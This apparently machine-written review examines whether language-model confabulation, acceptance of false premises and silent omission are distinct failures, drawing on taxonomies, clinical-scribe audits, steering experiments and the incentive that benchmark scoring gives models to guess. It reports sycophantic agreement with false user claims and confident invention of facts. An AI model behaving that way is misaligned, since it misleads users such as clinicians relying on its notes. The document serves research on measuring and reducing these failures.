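# Confabulation, Premise Acceptance and Omission in Language Models: Are They Separate Failures?

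## What are the three failures, and what would show that they are separate?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft records, and the text they produce can mislead readers in three ways. Confabulation is stating as fact something that the user did not supply and that neither the model's sources nor the world supports. Premise acceptance is answering as if a false assumption in the user's request were true. Omission is leaving out, without saying so, information that the task required and the model had available.

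If the three failures share a cause, a developer could hope to reduce them all with one fix and track them with one score. If they do not, reducing invention may leave the other two unchanged or make them worse. Researchers disagree about related cases. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that hallucination (confidently asserting falsehoods) is formally the same problem as sycophancy (shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants). On that account, the model optimises a stand-in for the real goal in both cases, either fluency in place of accuracy or agreement in place of honesty. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophancy itself splits into parts, which they could strengthen or weaken one at a time.

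### A telephone consultation

Suppose a doctor speaks to a patient by telephone about a cough. The patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and nobody examines the patient's chest. The doctor then gives a model the transcript and asks for a note of the consultation, "including what the chest examination showed". The model's note describes the cough correctly, but it also includes a smoking habit that nobody mentioned (confabulation), reports a clear chest (premise acceptance) and leaves out the allergy (omission). *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial note-writing products, found examination findings in notes of telephone calls and also found notes with missing allergy answers.

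The doctor's phrase "the chest examination" assumes that an examination took place without asserting it. Linguists call this a presupposition, meaning information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists descriptions of this kind among the standard triggers, since they presuppose that the thing described exists. The presupposition remains when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. "Was the chest examination normal?" still assumes an examination, and a plain yes or no doesn't challenge that assumption. Listeners often adjust their beliefs to fit what a speaker presupposes, which linguists call accommodation, and conversation would be slow if they didn't. Premise acceptance is accommodation of a false presupposition.

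*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a workable scoring rule for premise acceptance. A second model judges the reply, given the question, the false presupposition and the correct information. It scores the reply 1 if it challenges or corrects the presupposition, openly or by implication, and 0 if it continues as if the presupposition were true. If the question falsely presupposed a physical examination, "This was a telephone call, so no examination took place" would score 1 and "Chest clear" would score 0.

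The clear chest is also an invention, so the categories overlap here. The request called for a finding and the transcript contained none, so once the model treated the examination as real, it had to make up any finding it wrote. Some researchers count such cases as confabulation alone. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model running on a personal device received 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about entities that do not exist. It declined to answer or corrected the premise in 30.9% of cases, and the study counts the other 69.1% as "confident confabulation". *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) uses a single truthfulness scale, gives the worst score to a reply that "invents facts or agrees with user errors", and reports a correlation of 0.40 between that scale and sycophancy. Agreeing with a user's error raises both scores, so the scoring produces part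 of the correlation. The study also covers only Google's Gemini models, and its main judge is one of the models it evaluates.

From here on, when a model accepts a falsehood supplied by the user, that counts as premise acceptance. Any detail the model adds beyond the falsehood also counts as confabulation, so one sentence may carry both labels.

| In the note | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoker" | Confabulation | Neither the transcript nor the request contains it |
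| "Chest examined" | Premise acceptance | It repeats the doctor's assumption and adds nothing |
| "Chest clear on examination" | Premise acceptance and confabulation | The examination comes from the request, the finding from the model |
| No mention of the allergy | Omission | The task required it and the transcript held it |
| "Allergies: see transcript" | None | The reader knows that something is missing and where to look |

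The note also leaves out the fact that no examination took place. This is part of accepting the premise and does not count as a separate omission. Otherwise every case of premise acceptance would also be an omission by definition, and no measurement could separate the two.

Sycophancy also overlaps with premise acceptance, but a model can accept a premise without being sycophantic, because it lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to connect "telephone" with "no examination". In their main experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against mistaking such failures for sycophancy by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

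### Terms for measuring and changing a model

The smoking habit and the clear chest are commission errors, which are errors in what the output contains. Two fractions help distinguish these from omissions. Claim precision is the share of an output's claims that are supported, and fact recall is the share of the required facts that the output contains. Suppose 18 of the note's 20 claims are supported, and the note includes 11 of the 12 facts from the consultation that belong in it. Claim precision is then 18/20, or 0.90, and fact recall is 11/12, or about 0.92. A note consisting of one true sentence would score 1.0 on precision but 1/12 on recall. Neither fraction separates confabulation from premise acceptance, because both errors lower precision in the same way. To separate them, an evaluator needs requests whose premises are known to be false.

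The evaluator also needs requests with sound premises, because a model that disputed every request would never accept a false premise but would be useless. Disputing a sound premise is a false challenge. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) criticises existing work for concentrating on false-premise questions and often ignoring how the same methods treat ordinary ones. Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, is similarly unhelpful when the model could have answered.

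These trade-offs make it easy to mistake a change in caution for a gain in ability. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. Without the instruction, the model openly contested none of the false premises in the test. With the instruction, it contested 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. The instruction mostly moved the model's operating point, its position on a trade-off between two kinds of error, and did little to improve its ability to tell false premises from sound ones.

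Researchers measure that ability with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case with the failure above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC does not depend on any single cut-off, a model or checker cannot raise it merely by flagging more cases.

The score can come from inside the model. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from these numbers, such as whether the question has an answer. Steering alters the activations. In the simplest method, the researcher averages the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not, to get a direction *w*. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation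 *h* with *h* + α*w*. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it.

Developers change models more permanently through training. They first train a model on raw text, then put it through post-training, which commonly uses human preferences. People compare answers, a second model is trained to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. If the people comparing answers like to be agreed with, the training rewards agreement. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, reports that sycophancy appears to come from this kind of training.

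### Four tests

The reasoning behind the tests comes from the study of brain injury. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic form, double dissociation: if one injury impairs speech production but not comprehension, and another impairs comprehension but not production, the two functions are to some degree independent. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models' failure rates and warning signals, and in the effects of deliberate interventions and practical remedies.

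The **variation test** measures the rates of all three failures across many models and tasks to see whether a model that is bad at one is predictably bad at the others. General ability complicates the result, since a stronger model may do better on everything, and so does the format of the test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks for the same capability did, and in some cases a shared task structure or scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject. A strong correlation between confabulation and premise acceptance would therefore be weak evidence of a common cause.

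Two measures can also diverge when a single factor drives both. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) asked people to rate sentences either for overall acceptability or for grammar alone. Some kinds of sentence scored higher on acceptability and others on grammar, which looks like two separate judgements. But when the researchers plotted one rating against the other, the points were consistent with a single line or curve, apart from noise. That is the pattern expected if one factor drives both ratings and each rating only ever rises or only ever falls with it.

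*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single process can push two measures in opposite directions, provided that both measures rise with the process. Confabulation and omission may well break that condition. A model that writes more has more chances to invent things and fewer chances to leave things out, so readiness to write alone would raise the confabulation rate and lower the omission rate. Rates that move in opposite directions are therefore not evidence that the failures are separate. Two systems with the same confabulation rate and clearly different omission rates would be better evidence, though a study would have to rule out general ability as the second factor.

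One test of whether the failures are separate is whether different signals predict them. Wagner compared wrong answers to answerable questions with answers to unanswerable ones. Across five models, a classifier using the model's confidence in its own words distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable from unanswerable questions with only 0.54 to 0.67. Probes on the activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 0.97 to 0.99. Much of that success was superficial, because a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner declines to call the result a strict double dissociation, since the activations also carried information about correctness.

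The **intervention test** is whether one failure can be changed without changing the others. Finding separate signals is not enough to show this, because a model may represent two things along different directions and still not use them independently, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out. They steered one behaviour and measured the effect on the others. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours (agreement with true claims and flattery) changed by about 1 point. The separation was weaker elsewhere. In a smaller Llama model, steering flattery changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

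An experiment of this kind can also count against separateness. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes one in which researchers perturb neurons associated with hallucination and measure whether the model then yields more to false premises, false context and user pushback. If the same perturbation affected all three, that would point to a shared mechanism. A clean double dissociation would show that researchers can control the failures separately, but not that the failures depend on separate components. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that such patterns can arise in distributed systems that have no separate components, including connectionist networks, and language models are connectionist networks.

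The **remedy test** checks whether the failures respond to different fixes. The developer applies a practical fix, such as an instruction, further training or a second model that checks the draft, and measures all three failures before and after, along with abstentions and false challenges. If told to include only what the transcript supports, the model in the example might stop mentioning the smoking habit and the clear chest but still leave out the allergy.

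Two failures can look separate on some of these tests and not on others. One reason is that checkers may detect one kind of error better than another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and had model judges score both. Eight judge designs ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact (chance is 50%). They suggest that omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text to point at. This would be true whatever made the writer drop the fact, so the two kinds of error can need different detectors even if they have the same cause.

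An imprecise intervention, by contrast, can change separable behaviours together. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a steering direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, and so shifts them all. This would explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a single thing despite the finding that it has separable parts. A fix developed on examples that mix invented content with accepted premises could likewise reduce both, even though a more precise fix would change each separately.

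Premise acceptance and confabulation overlap in the telephone note, which complicates the intervention and remedy tests. A fix that made the model notice the missing examination would also remove the invented finding, so confabulation would fall even if the model were still as likely to add a smoking habit. But a model that had stopped inventing findings could still write "chest examined". Anyone running either test therefore also has to count confabulation on requests with sound premises, where the model has no false assumption to fill in.

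## How do existing error taxonomies classify them?

Researchers designed most published error taxonomies to sort false statements, so the taxonomies cover confabulation in some detail. They usually treat omission as a subtype of another category, and few have a category for premise acceptance.

### Sorting errors by what they conflict with

A common division separates factuality errors, where an answer conflicts with the world, from faithfulness errors, where it conflicts with the input or with itself. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) takes this division from an earlier survey and splits it into 11 types of hallucination. It lists "information omission" and "baseless information" under faithfulness, and illustrates both with the task of correcting the sentence "The dog barked loudley at it's foe." The answer "The dog barked loudly" omits the foe, while an answer that turns the foe into a squirrel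 on a nearby branch adds baseless information. This scheme therefore counts omission as a kind of hallucination, even though nothing in the shortened sentence is false.

HAD has no type for premise acceptance, and the underlying division makes one hard to add. If a question rests on a false assumption and the model accepts it, the answer is faithful to the request but false about the world. An annotator could mark the answer as a factual error, but an error the model made unprompted would get the same label. In the telephone example, "chest examined" agrees with the doctor's request but contradicts the transcript, and both are part of the input.

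The HAD examples also cannot show whether different errors tend to occur together. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert a single error of a chosen type into a correct answer, so every flawed answer has only one label.

### Sorting by observed mistakes or by test design

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from models' mistakes instead. In the ErrorMap method, a language model receives a wrong answer, along with any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needed, checks the wrong answer against each item and gives the first major error a short label. It then groups the labels into categories, revising the list as new batches arrive. Applying this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, which has 17 categories. The most common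 is "missing required element", with 15.56% of the errors. "Factual error", which includes fabrication, has 5.72%.

The largest category is broader than omission, as two of its examples show. When a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, one model named the active ingredient but none of the 13 inactive ones, which it may not have known. Another model was asked to solve *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. It clearly left out something it had available, because it found all three solutions in its working but gave only one as its final answer.

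The category closest to premise acceptance is "error detection failure", at 0.7%. Its counterpart, "false positive detection", at 1.02%, resembles a false challenge. These shares are weak evidence of how often models accept false premises, because none of the 35 datasets consists of false-premise questions. ErrorMap also labels only the first major error, so an answer that accepted a false premise and then invented a detail would be counted once.

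*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the test item that produced them. Each of its 9,448 items is meant to isolate one source of failure: incorrect knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or failure to follow instructions. None of the sub-tasks is named for omission or false premises. A model's hallucination rate is 100 minus its percentage score, so marks lost for leaving something out of a summary count as hallucination, just as marks lost for inventing something do.

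This design assumes that a model fails an item for the reason the item was meant to test, which may not always hold. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks that demand reasoning or expert knowledge, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning and looked more like technical slips, such as miscounting or leaving out a required element.

### Sorting by geometry, by trigger and by experience

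*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) relates its categories to the positions of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. An unfaithful answer stays closer to the question than to the document it should have drawn on. A confabulated answer introduces an entity or mechanism that does not exist, which moves it away from the question in an unusual direction. A factual error is a wrong detail in an otherwise plausible answer, and it cannot be detected from the embeddings' positions.

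Marín's confabulation score reached an AUROC of 0.958 on 142 examples written to be typical confabulations, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on three benchmarks that other researchers annotated. The border between confabulation and factual error is therefore much clearer in typical examples than in other data. Marín has no category for omission, and a note that followed the transcript closely but left out the allergy could well pass as grounded.

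*Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, does include false presupposition in its taxonomy. In this small University of Ljubljana study, three cognitive science students labelled 608 answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to prompts meant to elicit confabulation. They found confabulation in 359 answers and used eight types to classify it, including false presupposition, knowledge gap, demand for precision and authority appeal. Most of these types are named after what in the prompt set off the error, so premise acceptance is classified as a trigger for confabulation rather than a separate failure.

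The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" broadly, for false content that a system presents with confidence. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, argues that this category merges six patterns, including filling gaps with plausible inventions and presenting partial work as complete. Beyer's list of 22 patterns covers all three failures. The list came from one person's legal research with Anthropic's model Claude, which also helped write it, and nobody has tested whether other users would classify errors the same way.

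| Scheme | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, as Beyer reads it | Confabulation | No separate category | Part of confabulation, when partial work passes as complete |
| Factuality and faithfulness | Either side, depending on the task | No category | Faithfulness |
| HAD, Xu and colleagues | Several types, including baseless information and fabricated entity | No category | Information omission, under faithfulness |
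| ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Factual error | No category; the nearest is error detection failure | Missing required element |
| Geometric taxonomy, Marín | Confabulation or factual error | No category | No category |
| PRISM, Wu and colleagues | Knowledge error or knowledge missing | No category | No category |
| Annotation study, Česnik and colleagues | Several types, mostly named after triggers | False presupposition | No category |
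| User's taxonomy, Beyer | Interpolation error | Framing persistence | Omission under complexity, or completeness illusion |

### Rival meanings of "confabulation"

Suppose a hospital opened in 1926 and a model, asked for the year, confidently answers 1962. This is a confabulation in NIST's sense. This report uses the term almost as broadly, but excludes falsehoods the user supplied.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are wrong and vary arbitrarily between samples. Their detection method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. For example, a model that dates an event to 1962, then 1948, then 1971 is confabulating by this definition, while one that gives the same wrong date every time is making a different kind of error, perhaps because it learned the wrong date.

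Marín would classify the wrong year as a factual error in both cases, because a year is the right kind of answer. An answer that credited the hospital with a treatment that does not exist would be confabulation. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* also used "confabulation" for answers about non-existent things, but the user's question had introduced those things.

Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease used the older, clinical meaning of confabulation. It distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked confabulation, which consists of briefer wrong answers to direct questions. *The Character of Confabulation*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies this distinction to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answering trivia questions. It measures how uncertain the model was about each word or word fragment, how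 much the model elaborated, and how far its reported confidence differed from its actual confidence.

With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and confabulated on 66%, while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%. The questions were all direct, so "provoked" here describes the style of the answer, not what prompted it.

These differences affect what a detection result means. A method that measures variation between samples will miss the model that answers 1962 every time, even if it reliably detects confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define it.

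### How well do annotators agree?

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. For HAD, two annotators checked whether each inserted error fitted its intended type and agreed on 80.56% of items. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when most items pass, as they did here. If the reported pass rate of 66.37% is the share that both annotators accepted, kappa is a little under 0.5. Both annotators were also co-authors of the study, and they only had to accept or reject a proposed label, which is easier than choosing among 11 labels.

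The detector that Xu and colleagues trained on these types confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output, and errors about a single fact with errors that involve several. This suggests that these pairs are hard to tell apart, though people may confuse different ones. Česnik and colleagues report that some of their categories were hard to separate in borderline cases, but they don't say which. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between answers with the variation between annotators. It was 0.605 for a single annotator and 0.821 for the average of all three.

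Other figures compare two sets of judgements, at least one of them made automatically. *The Character of Confabulation* reports a kappa of 0.71 between automatic and hand labels on 50 examples. For ErrorAtlas, a second model preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one in 92% of cases, but this is an easy test when most of the alternatives are plainly wrong.

In medicine, people disagree about whether something is an error at all. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a coefficient interpreted like kappa. Fox and colleagues also cite a UK regulator's trial in which a model judge classed omissions from radiology reports as grounding failures, while radiologists treated omissions and grounding failures as separate.

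Written criteria probably improve agreement. In their work on model judges, Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious clinical details were, and the agreement between them (kappa) was 0.177. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.662, although one of the models and the set of details had also changed. None of these figures measures whether people given the same faulty answers would agree on which were confabulation, premise acceptance or omission.

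### Counts from clinical notes

In studies of ambient scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, the proportion of errors that are omissions depends heavily on how errors are counted. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial products. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors across these three audits, compared with 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' census of three deployed scribes.

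| Audit | Omission | Addition | Wrong output | Irrelevant or misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, one product | 83% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Biro and colleagues, the other product | 54% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | Not separate | Not separate | No class |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% | No class |
| Fox and colleagues (6.6% unplaced) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

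Some of this spread comes from the products, since the same reviewers found very different mixes of errors in the two that Biro tested. But the audits also looked for errors in different ways. Anderson and Kernberg graded notes against lists of key elements for each case, which makes omissions easy to spot. In the census, a model searched 565 notes from 142 consultations and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review. Two models were then told to refute each one if they could defend doing so, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 177 notes (31.3%).

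Fox and colleagues tested how much this strictness affected the result by reviewing 1,295 of the proposed errors again. One model upheld 9.3% of them when told to refute whatever it could, and 79.0% when given the same evidence but told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The mix of error types also varied with the model doing the review. Under the strict instruction, omissions were 22.3% of the errors one model upheld and 33.9% of those another did.

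Under the strict standard, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Reviewers can check a stated fact against the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. If they had upheld the 1,284 proposed omissions at the same rate as the fabrications, there would have been about 316 verified omissions instead of 78, and omission would have been the largest class.

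Part of the gap depends on the reviewers' rule that a fact does not count as omitted if it appears elsewhere in the note. That was the reason for rejecting 10 of the 40 rejected omissions sampled. An auditor who expects an allergy in the allergy section would count some of those 10 as omissions.

Human checks suggest that the census counts fewer errors than clinicians would. Two clinicians judged samples of the flagged errors without knowing which ones the models had verified. They accepted 32 of the 33 verified errors, but also all 13 rejected ones they saw. However, they may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged.

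Studies report more similar rates when they count the same thing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians checked 356 of their own draft notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. The methods were very different, so the similarity may be partly luck.

The census also shows that real errors can fit more than one class. Its largest cluster has 111 findings. A model labelled the cluster as omissions of allergies and medication, but 20 of the findings came from the search for fabrications. In one of these, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy.

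Another error did not fit any category. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but two products recorded the splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so it was not invented, but the consultation as a whole did not support the claim that it was applied.

Fox and colleagues classed the examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls as additions. Unlike the doctor in the telephone example, nobody had asked these products for examination findings. A standard examination heading in a product's note format could have had the same effect as a request, but the census did not test for this.

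## Why do models invent content?

When a model gives 1962 as the opening year of a hospital that opened in 1926, it may never have learned the right year. That would explain why it couldn't answer correctly, but not why it guessed instead of saying that it didn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the wrong answers to the first stage of training, on raw text, and the guessing to the way developers score models afterwards.

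### Facts missing from the training text

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from many examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give the right date only for people whose birthdays were in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

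Facts that appear once in the training text matter because they indicate how many never appear. The estimate comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she saw. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, birthdays that appear once in the training text indicate how many it leaves out. The model may reproduce the birthdays it saw once correctly and still be wrong about the ones it never saw.

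The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 0.20 and *N* is one billion, the second and third terms are about 0.005 each, so the error rate is at least 0.19 − δ. If *N* is one million, the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ.

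The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces text to which it assigns a fairly high probability and how often such text occurs in the training data. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Confabulation is therefore a by-product of imitating the training text well, and a developer could avoid it by making the model imitate that text less closely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a similar bound for a simpler setting, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

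### Why scoring rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever its guess has some chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. If the guess is right with probability *p*, its expected score is:

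*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 30% guess | Average score, 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
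| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. On plain accuracy, the guesser scores 72 and the abstainer 60. If one point is deducted for each wrong answer, the guesser's score falls to 44, below the abstainer's 60. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some invented content.

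This shows that developers who optimise for benchmarks have a reason to produce models that guess. It does not show how much confabulation the incentive causes, since Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested three small models on 784 factual questions, and all three got 30% to 32% right. But on questions about events after the training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 97.5% of those it did not get right, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ a lot in how often they guess. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, although the models differ in other ways too.

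### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the requested fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

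Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The main unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. Effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

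The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Models use an operation called attention to carry information from earlier words to later ones. A model normally retrieves facts such as a birthplace by attending to the person's name, and strengthening the feature reduced that attention.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer is the default and features for familiar names suppress that default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, hallucinations can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge needed to answer. If so, a famous hospital could be riskier to ask about than an obscure one, because its name could suppress the refusal even if the model had never learned the year it opened.

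Kazei found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It attempted every older question, including obscure ones that it got wrong about two-thirds of the time. Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marked confabulation, and found only features related to topic, phrasing and formatting. Refusals did have a clear marker. Strengthening it made a refusal phrase, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", the model's most likely opening on all 30 of the wrongly answered questions tested. But the model went on to refuse in only about a third of the resulting answers, and in most of the others it still gave a wrong answer.

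Kazei concludes that confabulation in this model is just an ordinary attempt at an answer with the fact missing. The search was not exhaustive, since the dictionary came from the model's base version and captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every model has a "confabulation feature" that developers could switch off.

### A direction for invented entities

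Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found a direction in a model's activations that changed how much the model confabulated. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, including proteins, celebrities, airports and legal questions. Some prompts named real entities and others named invented ones, such as "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". To find the direction, the researchers recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model just before it began to answer, reduced them to a few components, and took the difference between the averages for the two kinds of prompt.

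A classifier trained on seven categories could tell real from invented entities in the eighth with 92.5% to 100% accuracy. Training on a single category was less reliable. A classifier trained only on the medical prompts scored 50% to 58% on the others, where 50% is chance. The signal also depended on what the prompt asked. When the training prompts asked for the last letter of a celebrity's name, accuracy on the other categories fell to 50.3%, so unfamiliar names alone do not seem to explain the result.

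Ardoin and colleagues took the direction from the celebrity prompts and used it to steer the model on all the other categories. Steering against the direction reduced confabulation, and at moderate strengths it left answers about real entities largely unaffected. At extreme strengths, the model also denied knowledge of real entities, and strong steering could make its text incoherent. The researchers plot the effect against steering strength but give no overall percentage, so it is hard to compare with other results.

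The design also mixes two of the failures. A question about the early signs of an invented disorder presupposes that the disorder exists, so a model that lists symptoms has both accepted a false premise and confabulated. When Ardoin and colleagues steered the model away from confabulation, it replied that there was no such disorder. The direction may therefore control premise acceptance, confabulation or both. Ferrando and colleagues took their entities from Wikidata, a public database, so most of their questions had true premises and their results are better evidence about confabulation alone.

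Sorting prompts by entity also misses invented claims about real things. When asked about Hangzhou's airport, the Llama model answered that it serves over 1.5 million passengers a day. That would be more than 500 million a year, several times the traffic of any airport in the world, yet the prompt belongs to the "known" group.

### Wrong answers when the right one was available

Missing facts do not fully explain confabulation. Simhi and colleagues (2025) documented cases in which models gave wrong answers with high certainty even though they demonstrably had the correct knowledge. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases by examining the probabilities a model assigns as it begins its answer.

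A model can give a wrong answer because it splits its probability between different wordings of the right one. For one question, the right answer was "Saint Basil's Cathedral". The model gave about half of its probability to openings that fit this answer, but split it between "Saint", "St" and another form. It instead began its answer with "Mos", for Moscow, which was the most probable single opening at 0.31. Yeom and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a "commitment failure" if the openings that fit the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers across nine instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), and the share rose with model size.

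Those figures overstate how often the model had the answer. In about 80% of the cases, the model began with a fitting word and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to "Adam Smith". Counting only the cases where the opening word was wrong lowers the range to between 2.9% and 10.2% of errors. Among the Llama models, these cases still rose from 84 in the smallest to 170 in the largest on the same number of questions, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

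"Knowing the answer" also overstates what happened in many of these cases. The right answer was available to the instruction-tuned models, but on average they gave the wrong opening more probability than all the right ones combined. The ratio was highest in the largest Qwen model, at 1.65.
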